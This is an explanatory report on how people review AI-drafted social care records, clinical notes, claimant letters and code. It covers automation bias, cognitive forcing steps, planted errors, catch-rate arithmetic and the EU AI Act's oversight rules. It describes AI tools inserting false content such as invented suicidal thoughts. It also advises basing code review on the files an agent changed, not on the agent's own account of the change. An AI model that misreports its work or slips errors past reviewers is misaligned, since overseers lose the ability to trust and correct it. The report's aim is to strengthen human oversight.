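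Many of the social workers were enthusiastic, and some had stopped working in the evenings for the first time in years. But they had no shared idea of what checking a record involved. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, said in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some skimmed a record for two minutes and pasted it into the system, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, reports that some spent hours checking.

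In one record, an AI tool had written that a person was having suicidal thoughts, although the person had said nothing of the kind. The social worker caught that error, but others got through. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen a child's file with wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat. The errors remained because a colleague had "not really proofread it properly".

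Bruff reported that nobody interviewed said errors remained in their own records, but several worried about their colleagues' records, so some of them must be wrong about one or the other. Reviewers don't know about the errors they missed, so their confidence is weak evidence that the review works. The study doesn't show how common the remaining errors are, because the researchers interviewed people and did not compare records with recordings.

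The local authorities mostly measured time saved and left the checking to individual social workers, with little guidance on how to do it. The institute's report, quoted by Rowley in *Scribe and Prejudice*, finds that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, while some know little about the risks. Parker adds that an individual reviewer may be unable to detect some faults, such as a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries.

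A second reader helps only if they have something to check the text against. At the same event, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said that staff there must edit every note and that managers then check that the notes are personal and don't look AI-written. This should improve the language, but it is unlikely to reveal an invented or missing symptom, because the manager was not in the room.

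### Asking reviewers to judge first

One remedy for anchoring is to make people commit to a view before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. This supports linking each statement in a summary to a short source passage rather than adding a page of reasoning.

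Forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing steps tested reduced the bias, and they were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

The most relevant test for assisted writing is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan along with its draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental effort. Doing both exercises may have been no help,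 or even harmful.

Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although it worked less well. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people disliked the most effective forcing steps, so a staff vote is a bad way to choose which step to use.

At the housing association, an officer could read the tenant's message and note what the reply must cover before opening the draft. An officer who has written "water near the light, urgent" is unlikely to approve a letter that offers a visit on Friday. For code, the reviewer could write down what the program should do with two or three awkward inputs before reading the code. This takes a minute or two each time, so it is most worthwhile for messages that might hide something serious.

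### Highlighting, planted errors and rotation

Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical details such as the names of medicines, but they did not test this. Highlighting might have helped reviewers notice the misspelt medicine in their experiment, but it could not have helped them notice the ketoacidosis, because the draft didn't mention it.

Software that marks what is missing from a document looks more promising, although clinicians' gains from it in Bedi and colleagues' study could be due to chance. Any kind of marking may also lead people to skip unmarked text. A team can test this by hiding a few errors in unmarked passages.

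Planted errors can also show how well a review works from week to week. Beck and colleagues propose placing deliberately wrong items throughout a task to see whether people notice them. Suppose the housing association plants errors in 20 letters over a month, and its officers correct 12. Their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. If they caught 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to 50% to 69%. Either result is more informative than a log showing that every letter was signed.

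The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, including omissions and wrong promises. If they are all spelling mistakes, officers will appear to perform well and will learn to look for spelling mistakes. Staff should know that tests occur, and the software must hold back any letter with a planted error that an officer approves. Planted errors might also keep officers alert by making errors less rare, but this is a guess.

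Rotation, in which people take turns reviewing, also assumes that attention falls over time. None of the experiments described here tested it. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, which could mean that they got bored or got better at the task. Rotation also has a drawback, because an officer who knows a tenant may notice a mistake that a newcomer would miss. Shorter spells of reviewing, mixed with other work, would keep that knowledge in use.

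### Withholding output when the model is unsure

If wrong suggestions mislead people, the software could withhold suggestions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues also tested this. For about half of their clinicians, the model withheld its wrong estimates, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it "defers to you". The clinicians first had to confirm that they understood this to mean the patient might or might not have the condition.

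| | No AI | Wrong estimates shown | Wrong estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to give a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong estimates recovered at least some of the lost accuracy. The remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be chance, so the recovery may have been complete. Unnecessary treatment returned to its original level. But clinicians still failed to give needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong estimates, and too little treatment may be more dangerous for these patients than too much.

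When the model did not mention a condition, the clinicians may have concluded that the patient did not have it. Or the causes the model displayed may have come to mind more easily than those it did not display. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the share of treatments missed was only two percentage points higher with AI than without it, while among the others it was 13 points higher. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, so it is unclear whether training would help.

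The test favoured the method because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A real system would have to estimate when it was likely to be wrong, and would sometimes show a wrong answer anyway.

The model in the experiment produced scores, not text, but a gap in a document could mislead people in the same way. If a scribe can't hear the answer to a question about allergies and leaves the heading blank, the next doctor may conclude that the patient has no allergies. It is safer to write "Answer inaudible. Ask the patient." because the doctor then knows to check.

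### Whether sign-off only shifts the blame

Reviewers miss so many errors that requiring their signature arguably serves mainly to protect the organisation. Khan's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (2026), discusses Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". A worker placed next to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green has made a similar criticism of government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. If people can't do the checking a policy assigns them, their signature makes a faulty system look safe and leaves them responsible for it.

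The social workers are close to this position. Their employers chose the tools and set the caseloads, but a social worker who misses an invented sentence could face professional or legal consequences.

A reviewer's signature also reassures the public, whether or not the reviewer catches any errors. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about an assessment of somebody's care needs. When they read that the social worker had used an AI tool, with no mention of a check, they rated the process much worse on almost every question. When they read that the social worker had checked the summary, they mostly approved, and they rated the process as more transparent than one with handwritten notes. They didn't know how thorough the check was.

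Laws have so far done little to close that gap. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias in its article on human oversight, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the wording weak and suggests the unsettled science may be why. Telling reviewers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. In the autocomplete experiments, warning people that the assistant was biased did not stop it from shifting their opinions.

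The reply to this criticism is that even imperfect review prevents harm. The physicians tested with planted errors still caught a third of them, and a social worker kept a false report of suicidal thoughts out of someone's file. At Stanford, the drafts clinicians used averaged fewer than half as many errors as the ones they discarded.

Both arguments can be right, because the critics object to treating a signature as proof of safety, and the defenders show only that review catches some errors. Review deserves credit for the share of errors it has been shown to catch. Reviewers need the source, enough knowledge to judge the output, the authority to reject it, and enough time. If an employer gives a reviewer two minutes and no recording, it is hard to see why the reviewer should be blamed for missing errors.

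Time for checking is the easiest of these to lose, because saving time is usually the reason for buying the tool. Parker argues that employers should reserve some of the saved time for checking. But one manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to test whether social workers could use the saved time to make two home visits a day instead of one.

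## Deciding how much oversight each deployment needs

An employer that sets aside time for checking still has to decide where to spend it. Five questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. How bad is an error that nobody detects? If the worst outcome is a wasted half-hour, checks on a sample are enough and the other questions hardly matter.
2. Can someone undo it? A wrong date in a shared file takes a minute to correct, but correcting a letter may come too late for a claimant who has already missed an appeal deadline.
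3. Can a reviewer detect it from the output alone? If not, the reviewer needs the source and enough time to use it. Approval without them should count as no review.
4. Does the training data cover the material well? If not, the error rate is likely to be higher than the supplier's figures suggest.
5. Who will see the output next? A colleague who attended the meeting may correct the summary. A claimant usually can't check a letter, and a payment system acts on whatever it receives.

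Severity comes first because measuring error rates takes work, which is wasted on a task where errors do no harm.

Aalto University also starts by asking how serious an error would be and how easily it could be reversed. It then asks whether the task needs expert judgement or someone accountable for it, and whether the output affects a person's rights, safety, access to services or important opportunities. The more serious the consequences, the stronger the case for having a person approve each output. The university also warns that judging work, whether a person's or a machine's, is tiring. An organisation that automates the routine work and leaves its staff only the judgements may therefore get worse judgements.

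### Counting the errors that remain

The answers are easier to compare as numbers:

remaining errors = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

At UC Davis, 5.3% of the AI-drafted notes that doctors assessed contained a potentially serious error, and the physicians tested with planted errors caught about a third of them. At those rates, 530 of every 10,000 clinical notes would start with a potentially serious error, reviewers would catch about 177, and about 353 flawed notes would enter the record.

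The two rates come from different studies, one of clinical notes and the other of replies to patients, so the result is only an illustration. It is also imprecise, because the 5.3% represents just 19 notes. Its 95% interval of 3.4% to 8.2% would leave about 230 to 550 flawed notes, even if the catch rate were exact. The formula also counts a note as sound once a reviewer has caught an error in it, although a second may remain.

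Either doubling the catch rate to two-thirds or halving the error rate would reduce the 353 flawed notes to 177. An organisation can therefore compare the price of better reviewing with the price of a better model.

Some errors do far more harm than others, so the organisation should calculate the remainder separately for each type of error and multiply it by the harm each error does. Suppose 480 of the 530 flawed notes would each cause a minor inconvenience, scored as one point of harm, and the other 50 would each endanger a patient, scored as 50 points.

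| Review | Minor errors left | Dangerous errors left | Total left | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a third of both types | 320 | 33 | 353 | About 1,990 points |
| Catches half of the minor errors and no dangerous ones | 240 | 50 | 290 | 2,740 points |

The second review leaves fewer flawed notes but does worse. Something similar could easily happen in practice, because a reviewer can see a misspelt name in the text but not an allergy that was left out.

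### Three deployments compared

A fictional benefits agency in an EU country wants to use a model to summarise internal meetings, draft letters to claimants and change its payment system's code. All the figures below are invented. Review costs are for staff time, and harm includes harm to claimants. For code, the error rate applies to changes that have passed the automatic tests.

| | Meeting summaries | Letters to claimants | Code changes that affect payments | Other code changes |
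|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number a month | 1,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 160 |
| Error rate | 8% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Average harm of an undetected error | €20 | €500 | €20,000 | €200 |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Average harm prevented by one review | €0.96 | €12 | €100 | €1 |
| Cost of one review | €7.50 | €3 | €50 | €50 |

The harm one review prevents, on average, is the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers catch times the harm of an error. If this harm exceeds the cost of the review, people should review every output.

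For the **meeting summaries**, the agency should choose sampled review. Checking all 1,000 would cost €7,500 and prevent €960 of harm. Checking 50 would cost €375 and correct only two or three of the month's 80 errors, but it would show whether the error rate was rising. The people who attended the meeting also receive the summary and can correct it. Full review becomes worthwhile once an average undetected error costs more than about €156. Errors in summaries of disciplinary hearings could easily cost more than that, because those summaries go into somebody's personnel file.

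The **letters** need full review, since €3 of an officer's time prevents €12 of harm. The agency also has to compare reviewed AI drafts with letters written entirely by staff. Suppose a staff-written letter takes 12 minutes, or €6, and 2% of them contain an equally serious error. Each then costs €16 on average (€6 in time and €10 in harm), compared with €11 for a reviewed AI draft (€3 in time and €8 in harm).

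If reviewers catch only a third of the errors, the AI draft costs €16.33 and the agency should not deploy the model. The break-even catch rate is 35%, so an agency that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch doesn't know whether its letters are better or worse than before.

If templates reduced the error rate to below 1%, reading every letter would cost more than the harm it prevented. Automatic checks with escalation would then be the better choice. Software would compare each sum and date with the case record and hold back any letter that didn't match.

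For the payment system, the agency should use automatic checks with escalation from the start. Software tests every change, and a developer reviews any change to the code that calculates amounts, selects recipients or sets payment dates. Reviewing those 40 changes costs €2,000 and prevents €4,000 of harm, while reviewing the other 160 would cost €8,000 and prevent €160. Escalation should depend on which files have changed, not on the agent's description of the change.

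Full review would be worthwhile if faults in the other changes cost more than €10,000 on average. That could happen in an old system where a change to a monthly report can also alter a payment.

The agency should keep the agent out of the payment code altogether if faults there are costly enough. Suppose developers need three more hours (€150) to make a payment change themselves, but only 0.3% of their changes still contain a serious fault after a colleague's review, compared with 0.5% of the agent's. The agent is then the better choice unless an average serious fault costs more than €75,000. It could well cost more if the agency can't recall payments or would take weeks to notice the fault.

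Nobody knows the harm of an average error, but a rough estimate is often enough, because full review of the letters is worthwhile at any average above €125. A more serious problem is that the agency keeps the savings while claimants suffer most of the harm. An average of €500 may combine many people who lose nothing with one who loses a home. The agency should therefore name outcomes that no saving can justify, such as wrongly ending somebody's housing support, and have a person check every letter that could cause one.

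### Comparing review with the time saved

Measured time savings can be smaller than buyers expect. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025.

Physicians with the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the usual-care group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which could be chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per visit with a scribe may have been larger. Both products may have improved since.

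If a doctor normally spends six minutes on a note, a 9.5% saving is 34 seconds. Over 10,000 notes, that is 95 hours. The measured time presumably includes the doctors' corrections, so the saving already allows for their usual review. Another minute of checking per note would take 167 hours and turn the saving into a loss. Thirty seconds might be enough to check the allergies and doses in each note, but not to compare the whole note with the consultation.

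In surveys, physicians with either scribe also reported less burnout and a lighter workload than the usual-care group, although these were secondary results that larger trials need to confirm. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". A scribe bought to relieve a clinic's doctors could still do so even if checking its notes took up all the time saved, unless the checking was just as exhausting as writing them.

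In the fictional agency, an AI-drafted letter takes six minutes to review and a staff-written one takes 12, so 2,000 letters save 200 hours a month. If a colleague monitors quality by spending 15 minutes comparing each of 200 approved letters with the case record, that uses a quarter of the time saved. This adds €0.75 per letter, which still leaves the AI drafts well ahead at a catch rate of 60%. The agency should account for this cost before it promises the saved hours to anyone.

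### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, as well as systems that are safety components of regulated products.

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

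Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or review time. A system could have a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a clear review screen, and its reviewers could still miss two-thirds of the errors. An organisation therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, even if it complies with the law.

#### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these four conditions narrowly. A provider can't obtain the exemption simply by adding a human reviewer.

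The draft's examples from public benefits show where the line falls:

| What the system does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits | Exempt if it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Transcribes and summarises an interview with an applicant | Exempt if the official was present and can check the summary |
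| Answers an official's legal questions about a particular person's application | High-risk, because the answers influence the decision |
| Flags applications for possible fraud | High-risk, even though an official then investigates |

A system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict their reliability or health, never qualifies for the exemption. A summary tool can also lose the exemption if it becomes part of a larger system. If a second program uses the summary to recommend whether to grant the benefit, the European Commission treats the two as one high-risk system.

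By this reasoning, a model that only polishes an officer's finished letter probably qualifies as improving completed human work, provided its edits don't change the claimant's rights or entitlements. A model that works out the entitlement while drafting the letter would be high-risk. Summarising ordinary internal meetings and writing software are not listed uses in themselves.

The exemption for summaries of medical reports is risky if officials stop opening the reports. They are then in effect deciding cases from the summaries, and someone can lose a benefit because a summary left out a diagnosis. An agency that relies on this exemption should check its logs to confirm that officials open the reports.

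Providers assess for themselves whether a system is exempt. According to the law firm Steptoe, they must still register an exempt system in an EU database, but they now have to supply less information.

#### Dates and duties now in force

The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026:

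| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system on the market before the rules begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline even if their design hasn't changed.

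Legislators delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. The classification guidelines are also still in draft. The Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a privacy software vendor.

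Every organisation that uses AI at work, including the agency with its meeting summaries, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. These measures must take account of the staff's experience and of the people the system will affect. The European Union softened this duty in 2026, and employers do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy. Training reviewers on errors from the organisation's own AI outputs would be a sensible way to meet the duty.

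#### Advice for government staff

In Ethos, a publication of Singapore's Civil Service College, Doshi-Velez and Glassman advise officials to test a system on their agency's own data before buying it. A poor result is a reason for concern, but a good one does not show that the system will work on the next set of documents. Their advice has no legal force.

Agencies could build or buy tools that show what each summary left out, so that officials can check summaries as they use them. For public comments, a tool might sort the omitted comments into groups. An official could then quickly dismiss a group of greetings and notice another about carers' problems. Doshi-Velez and Glassman make an exception for very specific uses, such as summarising highly procedural court hearings, where enough testing might make the summaries trustworthy.

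This advice only partly fits the agency's meeting summaries. Checking every summary against its source would take far more work than the harm it prevents justifies, but an official who is about to base a decision on a summary should check the points that matter for that decision.

### Keeping the decision up to date

How much oversight a deployment needs depends on how often the system makes errors and how often reviewers catch them, and both rates can change unnoticed. Providers of high-risk systems will have to maintain a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Other organisations can start with a few measurements of their own.

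A new model or prompt can introduce errors that the old one didn't make. The agency should record which model and prompt produced each letter, ask its supplier for notice of changes, and rerun a fixed set of test cases before using any new version for claimants' letters. It should then measure the error rate again on real work, because the test cases cover only problems somebody has already thought of.

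Editing rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If officers used to change 40% of drafts and now change 10%, the drafts may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading them closely. Planting errors in some drafts helps distinguish the two, because if officers still catch as many as before, the drafts have probably improved. A sudden rise in editing is also a useful warning, especially if it starts on the day of an update or affects only one kind of letter.

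Complaints reveal some errors that reviewers missed, but they arrive late and understate the problem. A claimant may complain about a wrong sum but never learn of a right to appeal that the letter left out. The agency should trace each complaint to the draft behind it and check similar letters for the same error.

Thresholds are best set before the results come in, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away. For the letters, they might be:

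| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Six or more serious errors in a monthly sample of 200 approved letters | Check another 200 immediately and look for a common cause |
| Officers catch fewer than 45 of 100 planted errors | Stop using AI drafts until the review improves |
| The model, prompt or template changes | Keep or restore full review until new measurements are in |
| No serious errors in 300 drafts checked before review | Consider automatic checks with escalation |

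With 4% of drafts flawed and a catch rate of 60%, about 1.6% of approved letters should contain a serious error, or about three in a sample of 200. Even at that rate, a monthly sample would contain six or more such letters about one month in ten, so the first response to a count of six is only to look further. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach six in about 62% of months. A threshold of eight would cause fewer false alarms but would detect the doubling in only 31% of months.

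The threshold for planted errors is higher than the break-even rate of 35% because 100 letters give only a rough estimate. If officers catch 45 of them, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 36% to 55%.

The agency should be slower to relax review than to tighten it. If it finds no errors in 300 drafts, the error rate is probably at most about 1%, the point at which full review of the letters stops being worthwhile. Even then, the agency could relax review for one routine type of letter first and keep checking a sample. If it stopped checking approved letters altogether, it could not tell when the error rate rose again.
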